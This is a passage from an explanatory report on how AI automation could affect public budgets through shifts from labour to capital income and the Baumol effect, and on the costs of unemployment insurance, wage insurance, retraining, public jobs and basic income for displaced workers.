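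If AI let the nurse treat 20 patients a day, the cost of a treatment would fall back to £20, while AI that helped only the factory would widen the gap. The effect also depends on wages rising. If AI replaced factory workers instead of helping them, the gains might go to the factory's owners, and the hospital's pay bill would hardly change.

### A model of European budgets

Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, put these forces into one model of the EU's 27 members. They start from an accounting identity:

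primary deficit = spending on public services − (labour tax rate × labour share) − (capital tax rate × capital share) − (consumption tax rate × private consumption) − everything else

Every amount is a percentage of value added, which is GDP before taxes on products. "Everything else" means other taxes minus pensions, benefits and the rest of government spending, and Bastani and colleagues hold it constant as a share of the economy. With fixed tax rates, the deficit can then change only if public services take a different share of the economy or income moves between labour and capital.

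The model has a market sector and a public-service sector, which covers public administration, defence, education, health and social work. In each sector, capital (machines and software) can do some tasks and only people can do the rest. Bastani and colleagues infer the split from wages, which make up 46% of value added in the market sector and 78% in public services. This implies that capital does about 54% of tasks in the market sector and 22% in public services. They model AI as an increase in capital's share of tasks in both sectors.

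A newly automated task costs 20% less than it did with a worker. Firms can rent as much capital as they like at a fixed world price, and everyone whose task disappears finds other work. Tax rates stay at their 2023 levels of 37% on labour and 19.6% on both capital and consumption.

In the benchmark scenario, the share of tasks done by capital rises by 5 percentage points in the market sector and 2.5 in public services. That is a large change by past standards, since labour shares have fallen by roughly 0.1 to 0.2 points a year in recent decades. At that pace, a 5-point fall would take 25 to 50 years, though AI might cause it much faster.

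When automation lowers firms' costs, they compete for workers until the savings have gone into higher wages. In the model, wages rise by 2.8% and the economy grows by 12%. Public services become 1.5% more expensive relative to market goods because producing them takes more labour. The model's formulas imply that this increase would be about 2.1% if AI automated nothing in public services, and about 0.9% if it automated them as fast as the market sector. Automating public services therefore weakens this rise in relative cost, known as the Baumol effect, but matching the market sector's pace would not remove it.

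### Services that keep up with demand, and services that stand still

The effect on the deficit depends on how much service the government provides in the richer economy. Bastani and colleagues compare two extremes. In one, public services follow demand, so the government provides what households would choose if they paid the cost themselves. In the other, the government freezes services in real terms, with the same number of school places and hospital treatments as before. The table applies the model's tax rates and results to the identity.

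| % of value added | Before AI | Services follow demand | Services frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on labour | 19.2 | 17.5 | 17.2 |
| Tax on capital | 9.4 | 10.3 | 10.5 |
| Tax on consumption | 16.0 | 16.0 | 16.4 |
| Spending on public services | 18.3 | 18.4 | 16.3 |
| Left for the rest of the budget | 26.3 | 25.5 | 27.9 |
| Change in the primary balance | | −0.87 | +1.54 |

The consumption tax in the table is higher than actual receipts because the model taxes everything the market sector produces. Using a rate that matches actual receipts changes the result for services that follow demand by only about 0.01 points, and freezing services then saves somewhat less.

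When public services follow demand, the deficit worsens by nearly 1% of value added, or about 0.8% of GDP, even though government receipts grow by about 10.5%. The economy grows by 12.6% (measured in the price of market goods) and spending on public services by 13%. For comparison, the European Commission expects ageing to add 1.2% of GDP to public spending in the EU between 2022 and 2070.

Almost all of this comes from the tax base. The labour share falls by 5 points in market production, which is 81.7% of the economy, and by 2.5 points in public services, which are the other 18.3%, so it falls by about 4.5 points overall. The EU taxes labour 17.4 points more heavily than capital, so moving 4.5 points of income from labour to capital reduces revenue by 0.79% of value added. The Baumol effect adds only 0.09%. Earlier models of the Baumol effect left out capital, so a fixed tax rate could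 always pay for a fixed share of spending, as in the lamp example. Once income can move to capital, the same tax rate no longer pays for that share.

The Baumol part could be larger in practice. Bastani and colleagues assume that, at constant prices, demand for public services grows in proportion to income. The history of American health spending suggests instead that people want to spend a larger share of their income on health care as they get richer. Bastani and colleagues also assume, based on Francois and Keinsley's (2023) estimates for 17 European countries, that when services become more expensive, people cut back by a smaller percentage than the price rises.

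Freezing public services would improve the budget balance by 1.5%, but the freeze would be very hard to sustain because private consumption would rise by 17% while schools and hospitals did no more than before. Services could grow by 7.3% without worsening the deficit, but people would want them to grow by 11.3%. Bastani and colleagues do not predict which path governments would take.

The OBR finds that the effect of faster growth on Britain's debt also depends on whether governments spend the extra revenue. If total factor productivity grew by 0.3 percentage points a year more than in its baseline, debt in 2075–76 would be lower by around 120% of GDP, largely because the OBR assumes that governments would not spend the extra revenue. When it instead holds spending constant as a share of GDP, which is closer to the record of the past fifty years, debt falls only slightly.

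### Why automating public services faster does not close the gap

In the model, automating public services faster makes the deficit slightly worse when services follow demand. If market automation rises by 5 points, the deficit worsens by 0.83% of value added with no AI automation in public services, by 0.87% in the benchmark, and by 0.92% if automation in public services keeps pace with the market sector.

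The reason is that all the extra income goes to the owners of capital. When software takes over work in a tax office, the clerks move to other jobs at the same pay, so total wages don't change. Each extra €100 of output brings in about €36 in tax on capital and consumption but adds about €45 to spending, because the government has let public services, pensions and the rest of its budget grow with the economy. Cheaper services make up only part of the difference. The deficit worsens by 0.35% even when AI automates ten more percentage points of public-service tasks and only one of market tasks.

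In this model, automating public services helps the budget if the government keeps the savings, but not if it spends them on providing more services, such as treating more hospital patients. If the government froze services, matching the market sector's automation would improve the balance by 1.78%, compared with 1.29% if it automated nothing.

Automating public services reduces the damage in only two of the 27 members, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, where labour and capital taxes are only about 7 points apart. The reduction is trivial, at 0.004 to 0.005 points. If automation saved 30% of a task's cost instead of 20%, it would help in seven countries. It is therefore clear that the deficit worsens in every country, but less clear whether public automation makes it slightly better or slightly worse.

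The gap between the two tax rates also explains most of the differences between countries.

| | Labour tax minus capital tax (points) | Deficit worsens if services follow demand (% of value added) | Deficit improves if services are frozen (% of value added) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | 29 | 1.43 | 0.98 |
| Greece | 28 | 1.38 | 1.77 |
| Sweden | 23 | 1.10 | 1.65 |
| Germany | 18 | 0.86 | 1.30 |
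| France | 12 | 0.59 | 1.93 |
| Netherlands | 7 | 0.42 | 2.53 |
| EU-27 | 17 | 0.87 | 1.54 |

The size of the public sector matters much less. Sweden and France devote about the same share of their economies to public services, yet Sweden's deficit worsens by almost twice as much as France's.

A single country's place in the ranking is only a rough guide. Bastani and colleagues apply the same shock everywhere, although firms in some countries will adopt AI faster than in others. They also count self-employment income as capital income. When they treat two-thirds of it as pay, Greece, which has many small businesses, falls from second place to twenty-third. Ireland's figures partly reflect profits that multinationals book there.

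### Foreign owners, indexed benefits and AI that helps workers

Europe buys much of its AI from American companies, so the owners of the new capital may live abroad. Bastani and colleagues test the extreme case in which Europeans keep the capital they already have and foreigners finance everything that automation adds. If governments froze services, foreign owners would receive about 11% of value added. Governments that taxed only their own residents' capital income would lose 2.2% of value added in capital tax, and another 2.2% in consumption tax because the owners would spend the money elsewhere. Together, these losses would turn a 1.5% improvement in public finances into a 2.9% deterioration.

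The deficit also worsens by 2.9% when services follow demand. Residents' incomes grow only through wages in this case, so people want hardly any more public services, and letting services follow demand has nearly the same effect as freezing them. If governments taxed capital income where firms use the capital, the deficit would worsen by only 0.8% when services follow demand and 0.2% when governments freeze them. Countries normally tax a company's profits where the company books them, so the effect on the deficit depends heavily on whether foreign AI firms book their profits in the countries where their customers are.

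The 2.9% is probably too high. It leaves out what Europeans own abroad, such as the shares in American technology companies that many pension funds hold. It also depends on pensions and other spending growing with domestic output, which in this case would grow far more than residents' income.

Savings on cash benefits could offset the whole worsening of the deficit. EU governments pay pensions and other benefits worth 17.6% of value added, almost as much as they spend on public services, and the benchmark assumes that these payments grow as fast as the economy. Many countries instead raise them with prices or wages. In the benchmark with services that follow demand, tying benefits to prices would save about 2.0% of value added, and tying them to wages about 1.5%. Either saving exceeds the 0.87% by which the deficit worsens. The savings would come from giving pensioners and claimants a smaller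 share of a richer economy. Payments linked to wages would rise by 2.8% while output rose by more than 12%. The savings would shrink if more people claimed benefits, or if governments lost income tax on the smaller pensions.

British experience suggests that governments do not keep such rules for long. By law, most benefits other than the state pension rise with inflation by default. The OBR estimates that if ministers followed that rule for fifty years, these benefits would lose more than half their value relative to pay and would cost 3.1% of GDP in 2075–76, compared with 6.4% if they rose with earnings. Yet spending on them averaged 6.0% of GDP over the four decades to 2018–19, with little trend, because ministers repeatedly decided otherwise.

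Britain's state pension, by contrast, rises each year under the "triple lock" by the highest of earnings growth, inflation and 2.5%. The OBR expects it to cost 8.6% of GDP in 2075–76, against about 6.8% if it rose only with earnings. If AI raised profits while pay grew by 1% a year, pensions would still rise by at least 2.5%, so the triple lock would become more expensive relative to wages.

The results also change if AI helps workers instead of replacing them. No income moves from labour to capital within either sector, so the tax-base loss, the main effect in the benchmark, disappears and only the Baumol effect remains. The model's formulas imply that if AI made every market-sector worker 5% more productive, the deficit would grow by about 0.2% of value added, because wages would rise and teachers and nurses would cost more. The same gain among public-service workers would shrink the deficit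 by about as much. If both sectors gained equally, the two effects would cancel out.

A government that plans to keep expanding services therefore has a budgetary reason to prefer tools that help doctors diagnose patients over software that replaces receptionists.

### What the model leaves out

Bastani and colleagues assume full employment, so they leave out the lost taxes and extra benefit payments when AI puts people out of work. They think this omission probably makes their results understate the pressure on budgets. They also leave out interest on the debt. If AI pushed up interest rates, as many economists expect, the total deficit would worsen by more than the primary deficit, which excludes interest.

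The model compares an economy before AI with one that has fully adjusted to it, and does not describe the years between. One variation, in which firms cannot obtain more capital, suggests how those years might look. The price of capital would rise, displaced workers would compete for the remaining jobs, and wages would fall by 9% to 10%. Public services would become about 6% cheaper, reversing the Baumol effect. But the economy would grow by only 0.6%, and the deficit would still worsen by 0.47% of value added if services followed demand. Budgets could therefore worsen before growth arrived.

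Some of the omitted factors would help the government's finances. New tasks that only people can do would support labour's share of income. Frozen tax thresholds would raise the average tax rate on labour as wages grew. The revenue loss would also be smaller if AI companies earned unusually large profits and governments taxed them more heavily than ordinary returns on capital.

### How much AI could save in health care

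The Baumol effect matters most for the long-term budget in health. The OBR projects that British health spending will rise from 8% of GDP to 13% by 2075–76, which means real growth of about 2.5% a year. An ageing population accounts for 0.4 percentage points of that, and rising incomes for another 1.2. The income figure assumes that demand for care grows by 0.8% for each 1% of growth in GDP, so rising incomes alone would make health spending shrink slightly relative to the economy.

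The remaining 1 point or so comes from what the OBR calls other cost pressures. In 2024 it attributed about three-quarters of these to the Baumol effect, and the rest mainly to chronic illness and the cost of new treatments. Without these pressures, health spending would reach only about 9% of GDP, and total public spending excluding interest would be 44% of GDP in 2075–76 instead of 49%.

The OBR says AI could reduce the pressures, as could tight government control of costs. If AI removed only the Baumol part, health spending would be roughly 10% of GDP. That would require AI to add about 0.75 percentage points to annual health-sector productivity growth for 45 years, by which time each unit of staff and equipment would produce about 40% more care than in the baseline. If AI raised productivity in the rest of the economy by more than the OBR assumes, health-sector productivity would have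 to grow even faster to keep up.

AI could also raise health spending. The OBR expects technology to put modest upward pressure on costs, partly because new treatments are expensive and cheap diagnosis often leads to expensive treatment. The effect may also vary between services. The OBR includes no Baumol effect for schools because education spending has not had the same long rise as a share of GDP. It plans to reconsider this in 2027.

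### What AI has saved so far

The British government's best-known estimate of potential savings is £45 billion a year, or about 1.4% of GDP, of which £36 billion would come from simplifying and automating services. In a written answer to the House of Lords in May, Baroness Lloyd of Effra called it "an estimate of opportunity, rather than a forecast or committed saving" (Parallel Parliament, *Public Sector*, 2026). The National Audit Office (NAO), which audits government spending, thinks departments will need better workforce planning to achieve these savings (Dunton, *Cabinet Office and HM Treasury urged to ‘up their game’*, 2026).

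The savings departments have reported are much smaller, and most have little to do with AI. According to HM Treasury's *2025-26 departmental efficiency and savings performance* (2026), departments saved £16 billion that year, or 4.1% of their day-to-day budgets, twice the 2% target. Only £9.2 billion of this was efficiency, meaning the same output for less money or more output for the same money. The other £7.2 billion came from changes such as lower demand or cancelled spending plans.

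Technology and digital transformation appears to be the smallest category of efficiency, at £366 million, less than 1% of the £45 billion. Technology probably contributed more than this, because departments can record the digital redesign of a service under another category, and about a quarter of the efficiencies had no breakdown. But the Treasury's examples are ordinary. The tax authority saved £26 million by cutting software licences and retiring old systems, and the benefits department saved £24 million by improving its website so that fewer people telephoned.

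Departments supplied the figures themselves, and the NAO did not audit them. The Institute for Government's *The government should back up its impressive savings and efficiencies figures* calls on the chancellor to publish as much detail as the previous government did. Markson (2025), in *NAO: Simple cost-cutting won't cut it*, reports the auditors' finding that some public bodies do not know what their activities cost, although the government spends about £450 billion a year on its operations. A department that doesn't know what a service cost before it introduced AI cannot show how much AI saved.

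Probation is an example of how a successful tool can leave the budget unchanged. Justice Transcribe records and summarises probation officers' meetings. In early pilots, the Ministry of Justice found that it cut note-taking time by 75%. More than 12,000 officers now have access to it, and it summarised over 1.5 million meetings between October 2025 and mid-September 2026, according to the ministry's *AI Action Plan Explorer*.

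The Ministry of Justice has not measured the time saved across the service. It applies "a broad operational assumption" of about 10 minutes saved per meeting (Ministry of Justice, 2026). Solicitor News' *Justice transcribes data records over 1 million probation meetings, summarised* notes that this ignores differences in the length and type of meeting and in the quality of the summaries. At 10 minutes each, 1.5 million meetings would free 250,000 hours, or about three working days for each officer over eleven months. At £30 an hour, that time would be worth £7.5 million.

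The Treasury may get none of this money back. The National Audit Office's *Productivity improvement*, a case study from October, presents the tool as a way to give officers more time for protecting the public and rehabilitating offenders. That may well be the best use of it, since better-supervised offenders may commit fewer crimes. But the ministry has chosen to expand the service rather than reduce spending, and this choice determines the result in Bastani and colleagues' model.

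Gareth Davies, the head of the NAO, has called for departments to publish their costs if they want gains from AI (Government Transformation, *NAO chief urges Whitehall to pair AI with cost transparency*, 2026). From 2026–27, large departments must disclose efficiencies in their annual accounts. The Treasury's current categories do not separate AI from other technology, so unless they change, the accounts will not show how much of the £45 billion has come from AI.

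## Income support for people who lose work

Bastani and colleagues' model assumes that everyone whose task is automated finds another job. In practice, some people would be out of work for a few months, some would take lower-paid jobs for the rest of their careers, and if AI became capable enough, some might never find paid work again. Unemployment insurance helps people who are between jobs, wage insurance helps those whose new jobs pay less, and a public job or a basic income helps those who can't find work.

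How long people need income support matters more to a government's budget than how much they need in any one year. If a single wave of unemployment adds 1.5% of GDP to a government's debt, and interest is 4% and growth 3.5%, keeping the larger debt stable as a share of GDP costs less than 0.01% of GDP a year. Permanent payments require permanently higher taxes or permanent cuts elsewhere.

### A few months without work

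Unemployment insurance in the United States generally pays laid-off workers about half their old wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks, though the rules vary by state. Employers fund it through a payroll tax. The programme is an automatic stabiliser, a tax or benefit that cushions a downturn without new legislation.

Suppose AI displaced 10% of the American labour force of 170 million within a year, and that each of those 17 million people had earned $70,000 and took 26 weeks to find another job. Half pay for 26 weeks is $17,500 each, so the benefits would cost about $300 billion, or 0.9% of GDP. The lost wages would also cut federal revenue by about 0.6% of GDP, by the arithmetic used earlier for Price and Suresh's scenario. Together, these would worsen the budget balance by about 1.5% of GDP that year, more than half of the current primary deficit. If the same number of people lost their jobs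 over ten years, the combined cost would be about 0.15% of GDP a year.

States pay unemployment benefits from funds built up through payroll taxes on employers. When the funds run out, states borrow from the federal government, and employers then pay higher taxes to refill them. After a wave of automation, it would cost more to employ people just as firms were deciding whether to hire again.

Half of a $70,000 salary is $673 a week, which is more than many states pay. Capping benefits at $450 a week would cut the cost in the example to about $200 billion, but workers would receive only a third of their old pay.

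Unemployment insurance generally leaves out contractors, the self-employed, many part-timers and people looking for their first job, according to Equitable Growth (2026), a research group in Washington. The last group includes the young graduates whom employers seem to have stopped hiring, and who have no previous wage for the insurance to replace. Congress widened eligibility during the pandemic, but the states administered the change badly, with many errors and a lot of fraud. It is also hard to tell when a freelance worker is unemployed.

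The cost of health insurance can use up most of the benefit in the United States, where most working-age people with private cover get it through an employer. Edwards (2026) considers this the main obstacle to any long-term unemployment programme. A laid-off worker can keep the employer's plan but must also pay the employer's share of the premium. The average family premium was about $27,000 in 2025, so 26 weeks of cover would take about $13,500 of the $17,500 in the example. Governments in countries with public health systems do not face this problem.

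Six months may also be too short for people in shrinking occupations, who may have to learn a different trade. If half of the 17 million were still out of work after 26 weeks, paying them for another 26 would cost about $150 billion. Critics usually object that longer benefits slow the search for work. Marinescu and Skandalis (2021), whom Dynan and colleagues cite, found that unemployed people search harder and accept lower pay as their benefits near an end.

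The objection that benefits discourage people from looking for work is weaker when jobs are scarce. If 100 people are competing for 50 vacancies, making all of them search harder mostly changes who gets hired. Landais, Michaillat and Saez (2018) showed that the best level of benefit is higher when jobs are scarce. So a government could reasonably pay higher benefits for longer during a wave of job losses and return to the normal rules afterwards.

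### A lower wage for good

Unemployment insurance stops when a worker takes a new job, even if the job pays far less than the old one. The lower pay often accounts for most of the worker's loss. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993) found that long-serving workers in Pennsylvania who left struggling firms were still earning about 25% less several years later. Couch and Placzek (2010) repeated the study in Connecticut and found losses of up to 15% after six years.

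A 45-year-old earning $70,000 whose pay fell by a fifth until retirement at 65 would lose $280,000 in wages. Unemployment insurance would replace $17,500.

Technological change makes the loss of earnings after a layoff worse. Braxton and Taska (2023) attribute nearly half of the average loss to it, because workers who lack the skills that new jobs in their occupation require move to lower-paid occupations. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) found that ten years after American telephone companies replaced operators with mechanical switches, the operators tended to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work.

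Office workers might do better. Manning and Aguirre (2026) found that people in jobs exposed to AI can, on average, change occupations more easily than others. But they also counted millions who would struggle to do so, many of them in clerical and administrative jobs.

Wage insurance pays workers who take a lower-paid job part of the difference between their old and new wages for a limited time. The United States offered it through Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme set up in 1962 for workers who lost their jobs to international trade. Workers aged 50 or over could receive half the difference for up to two years. Congress let the programme's authorisation lapse, and workers who lost their jobs after June 2022 cannot join.

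The best evidence on wage insurance comes from that scheme. In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) linked TAA petitions to Census Bureau employment records and followed 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms. They compared people who lost their jobs just after turning 50, and so qualified, with otherwise similar people who lost theirs just before 50 and did not. They also allowed for other public programmes whose rules differ by age.

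Eligible workers were more likely to have a job in the first two years and earned more in total over the longer run, mostly because they spent less time out of work. Hyman and co-authors report that the scheme also saved the government money on balance, because workers drew fewer benefits and paid tax on their earnings.

A rough calculation shows how a subsidy can pay for itself. A 52-year-old who earned $50,000 finds a job at $40,000 and receives a subsidy of $5,000 a year for two years, or $10,000 in total. Each month cut from the job search saves the government about $2,100 in unemployment benefit and brings in perhaps $650 more in tax. The government breaks even if the offer shortens the search by a little under four months. It loses the whole $10,000 on anyone who would have taken the job at the same time without the subsidy.

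NBER's *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, a summary of the same study, describes the main worry about wage insurance, that people may rush into a poor job and stay on low pay after the payments end. That does not seem to have happened much. An earlier study by Hyman and others (2021) found that eligible workers earned about as much in the long run as similar workers who did not qualify.

The savings are less certain in a bigger programme. The results come from people around 50 who had lost jobs to trade, at a time when other employers were hiring. With 17 million people searching at once, a subsidised worker might take a job that would have gone to an unsubsidised one, and the government would pay the subsidy without spending less on benefits.

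Wage insurance also covers only a small part of a permanent loss. The 45-year-old who loses $14,000 a year would receive $7,000 a year for two years, or 5% of the $280,000 loss. Wage insurance pays nothing to people who find no work. Some people also think it is unfair that two colleagues on the same pay would receive different amounts because one used to earn more.

Even so, wage insurance is fairly cheap. If all 17 million displaced workers in the example took jobs paying a fifth less, replacing half their lost pay would cost about $120 billion a year for two years. Shared among the other 153 million people in the labour force, that is about $780 each a year. Dynan and colleagues suggest such a premium as one way to fund wage insurance, because people who paid in would see the benefits as insurance they had earned. The alternative, general taxation, would also spread the cost to owners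 of capital.

The cost is far smaller in more ordinary times. An older Brookings proposal, *Insuring America's Workers in a New Era of Offshoring*, would have covered half of lost earnings, up to $10,000 a year, for two years. Its estimated cost was roughly $3.5 billion a year in prices at the time, about a thirtieth of the $120 billion above.

### Retraining

A displaced worker who learns a new skill may not need wage insurance. TAA paid for up to three years of training, along with case managers and allowances for job search and moving. But US public spending on training and employment services, as a share of GDP, is less than a fifth of the rich-country average.

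Economists have doubted for decades that such programmes do much. Katz and co-authors (2022) judged that American government schemes had a mixed record and rarely led to large, lasting gains in pay. Solon and Phil Gramm, a former Republican senator, are more critical in an article for the Hudson Institute, a conservative research group. They argue that past efforts to ease people into new jobs did little for them and cost society a lot, and that similar efforts now could leave millions idle.

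The evidence is better for some training programmes. Katz and co-authors found substantial and persistent gains from "sector-focused" training, which prepares people for occupations where local employers are short of staff. These programmes screen applicants first, teach both the occupation and general workplace skills, and help with problems outside the classroom. Because the screening picks people likely to succeed, governments cannot expect the same gains from training everyone a declining industry lets go. This kind of training also depends on employers having vacancies.

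Hyman (2022) studied the effects of the training and other support offered by Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA). Groups of workers had to petition for help, and a government investigator decided whether trade had caused their job losses. Some investigators approved more petitions than others, so Hyman could compare similar groups that got different decisions partly by luck. Over the next ten years, workers who got help earned about $50,000 more in total than those who did not. They also had higher wages and were more likely to be in the labour force. The annual earnings gain had faded away by the tenth year.

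The extra $50,000 in earnings is good for workers but not obviously good for the Treasury. If the government collected a quarter of it in tax, it would recover $12,500, so any package of training and benefits that cost more than this would add to debt. Hyman suspects that the gains faded because technology kept changing what employers wanted. If AI speeds that up, a three-year course is a poor investment. Dynan and colleagues favour short, repeatable courses tied closely to employers' needs.

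### When there is no work to find

The measures described so far depend on a job existing somewhere. In Dynan and colleagues' "capital wins" scenario, 6% of workers, about 10 million people, permanently lose their jobs. The government could pay them to work, help others leave the workforce to free up jobs, or give people money without asking them to work.

Public employment has a precedent in the Depression of the 1930s, when the Civilian Conservation Corps and the Works Progress Administration each employed about 3 million people out of a labour force of 50 million. The same share today would be 10 million people. Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman from Texas, wants a programme on this scale, funded by a tax on AI. Edwards proposes a smaller programme that would let people choose a public job instead of unemployment benefit, starting with an expanded AmeriCorps (the national service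 programme) and work such as taking the census.

Construction now needs more skill and machinery than it did in the 1930s, so Dynan and colleagues doubt that public works would employ many people. They think care for children and older people would be a better source of jobs, because much of it needs little training or equipment, many families will want it but be unable to pay, and the work would be useful.

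Governments could also let people retire sooner, for example by lowering the age for a full Social Security pension, which Congress raised from 65 to 67. Long-term unemployed Germans report a large rise in life satisfaction when they reach retirement, while people who retire from a job report little change. This suggests that unemployment makes people unhappy partly because it violates a social norm. But earlier retirement would undo one of the few measures that governments have taken to contain the cost of ageing, and it helps only if displaced workers can do the jobs that retirees leave.

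A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to everyone, whether or not they work. Dynan and colleagues estimate the cost of an annual payment of $15,000, slightly below the poverty line for a single person. Paying this to about 340 million Americans would cost $5.1 trillion a year, which is nearly as much as all federal spending apart from defence and interest, and about nine-tenths of federal revenue. Funding it with new taxes would raise federal revenue from 17.5% of GDP to about 33%.

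The table compares that with the cheaper alternatives. It assumes that GDP is $33 trillion and that 17 million people are out of work or, for wage insurance, in worse-paid work.

| Programme | People paid (millions) | Payment per person in a year | Annual cost | % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage insurance, half of a $14,000 loss | 17 | $7,000 | $119 billion | 0.4 |
| Cash only for people without work | 17 | $15,000 | $255 billion | 0.8 |
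| Unemployment insurance for 26 weeks | 17 | $17,500 | $298 billion | 0.9 |
| Public jobs at half the old wage | 17 | $35,000 | $595 billion | 1.8 |
| Basic income for adults | 267 | $15,000 | $4.0 trillion | 12 |
| Basic income for everyone | 340 | $15,000 | $5.1 trillion | 15 |

The gross cost of a universal payment overstates how much money it redistributes. If the government gave every adult $15,000 and charged everyone an extra 30% tax on income, a person earning $50,000 would pay $15,000 in extra tax and get it back. Only people earning less than $50,000 would gain overall. But everyone would pay the extra 30% on each additional dollar earned, so the gross cost is still a fair guide to how much tax rates would have to rise.

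Supporters of a basic income can point to several advantages if paid work disappears. Unemployment insurance and wage insurance are based on a previous wage, which a generation that never had jobs would lack. A basic income reaches freelancers and school leavers without any test of why they are out of work. It would also give money to people who spend it, at a time when most new income might be going to wealthy owners who save much of theirs.

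A basic income would also be easier to afford in a much richer economy, provided that the government could tax the growth. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, GDP grows by 15% in a year, which would add about as much output as the whole programme costs. This is also the scenario in which people would most need a basic income. The government could not afford one in an economy growing at 2%.

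One argument against a basic income is how it would distribute money. Hoynes and Rothstein (2019) calculated that, compared with existing programmes, it would send a far larger share to households with no children, old people or disabled people, and much more to middle-income households than to poor ones. Replacing existing benefits to pay for it would leave many people who now depend on them worse off.

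The most informative recent trial of how cash payments affect work gave $1,000 a month for three years to 1,000 Americans on low incomes, chosen at random, while 2,000 others received $50 a month. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (revised in 2025), found that recipients' other income fell by about $2,000 a year relative to the comparison group. This was roughly a sixth of the payment, so recipients were still about $10,000 a year better off. Recipients worked moderately less, but the researchers found no sign that they had used the extra time for other productive activity. They reported higher well-being only in the first year and were not significantly more likely to gain a degree.

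Other trials have had more favourable results. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a working paper from the American Enterprise Institute, counts at least 122 American pilots between 2017 and 2025, which paid $481 million to more than 40,000 people. In the 30 randomised trials with published results on employment, payments raised the share of people in work by an average of 0.8 percentage points. But only four of those trials paid 500 people or more, and small trials give imprecise estimates.

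This evidence does not show what a permanent national scheme would do. Few people would give up a career for three years of payments, and no one's taxes rose to fund the pilots. All 122 pilots together cost about a ten-thousandth of what the $15,000 basic income would cost in one year. If jobs are scarce, though, a moderate fall in the number of people looking for work might not matter.

People may also want work for reasons other than money. In a survey of 12,000 Americans, 67% said a future in which robots did almost every job would be mostly bad because people need jobs for purpose and dignity. Asked how people should then get an income, 39% chose guaranteed public jobs, 31% a monthly payment to every adult and 6% no general help. In an experiment in a refugee camp, a job improved people's mental well-being more than cash alone, and two-thirds of those employed were willing to keep working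 for a while without pay. People in a refugee camp have little else to do, so the experiment's results may not carry over to a rich country. The survey suggests that voters would be more willing to pay for public jobs than for a basic income.

Cheaper versions of a basic income give up some of its simplicity. Leaving out children would save about $1.1 trillion. Paying only $1,000 a year would cost $340 billion, but that is not enough to live on without a wage. Another option is a guarantee that shrinks as earnings rise. If it started at $15,000 and fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned, someone earning $20,000 would get $5,000, and payments would stop at $30,000 of earnings. This would cost a fraction of the $5.1 trillion needed for a full basic income, but with payroll tax included, low-paid workers would lose about 58 cents of every extra dollar they earned.

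### What governments have started to do

American proposals multiplied in 2026. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) calls the result "a soup, not a plan". The ideas address different problems on different timescales, and many would replace income without helping anyone find good work. The report sorts policies into four groups: brakes slow automation, steers influence the choices of workers and employers, buffers replace lost income, and shifts change the role of paid work or who owns the wealth.

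Most of the detailed plans begin by fixing unemployment insurance. Third Way, a centrist research group, wants a national minimum benefit, wider eligibility and payments that automatically last longer when layoffs rise. It would also add federal wage insurance for mid- and late-career workers. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* also calls for higher benefits that last longer. The same group's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, published in November, argues that today's workers should get help even though the pace of job losses is uncertain.

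The case for planning ahead is strongest for unemployment insurance, which costs little extra if few people lose their jobs. The cost of a better benefit formula rises with the number of people out of work, while a basic income costs the same whether AI displaces 17 million people or none.

Robert Litan of Brookings has promoted wage insurance for years. *Wage insurance* (Litan, 2016) presented it as an idea both parties could support, and this autumn Litan published *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, which includes cost estimates. Hertel-Fernandez (2026), in *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, would have trade unions run unemployment benefits and retraining, as unions have long helped to do in Sweden and Denmark. The plan is partly meant to rebuild union membership, so it would probably struggle to attract Republican votes.

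Other plans change with the severity of the shock. In *Resilient by Design*, Marinescu proposes longer benefits, retraining and wage insurance for people displaced by AI, and an income guarantee only if joblessness becomes widespread and lasting. Anthropic, the AI company, published a framework in June that also matches policies to the scale of disruption and aims to "buy time" for people to adapt. Anthropic has a commercial interest in governments managing the effects of AI rather than restricting it, but the tiered approach suits a government that cannot afford every policy at once.

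Congress is well behind in legislating for job losses caused by AI. Most of the bills reviewed in *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, by the research centre GovAI, would fund pilots, grants or tax credits for employers. GovAI doubts that these could grow fast enough if AI's effects arrived quickly. In May Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, was working on a bill to pay people displaced by AI while they retrained, according to The New York Times' *The Federal Safety Net Isn’t Ready for Artificial Intelligence*. Some states have moved ahead of Congress with proposals such as a "right to retraining".

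Other countries have mostly extended general schemes, in which eligibility does not depend on whether AI caused the job loss. Singapore had no unemployment benefit until April 2025, when it began paying lower- and middle-income workers who lose their jobs up to S$6,000 over six months if they look for work. South Korea pays a monthly allowance for up to six months to poorer jobseekers whom its employment insurance does not cover. The British government proposed in March 2025 to merge two benefits into a time-limited unemployment insurance paid at a higher rate. The European Union's fund for displaced workers helps after large layoffs, and since 2021 it has done so regardless of their cause.

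### Whether to reserve support for people displaced by AI

Limiting help to people who lose their jobs to AI would keep the cost down. American employers lay off or dismiss roughly 20 million people in an ordinary year, so a generous benefit for all of them would cost much more than one for the few displaced by AI. Voters may also be more willing to tax AI companies if the money goes to the people those companies displaced.

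It is hard to tell which workers lost their jobs because of AI. Economists with payroll records for millions of workers still disagree about how much of the fall in young people's employment AI explains, and a benefits office would have to decide case by case. Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) required similar decisions about jobs lost to trade. Its investigators could at least look for rising imports, but the outcome still depended partly on which investigator took the case. Equitable Growth found that the programme failed to reach many of the workers it was meant for.

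Employers' explanations would do little to show which workers lost their jobs to AI. Some companies already blame AI for layoffs that follow from earlier over-hiring, perhaps to impress investors. More would do so if it got their former staff a better benefit, and fewer if it brought the company a tax bill. Young graduates may be the first people AI harms, but they would probably miss out on the benefit because a hiring freeze involves no layoffs to certify.

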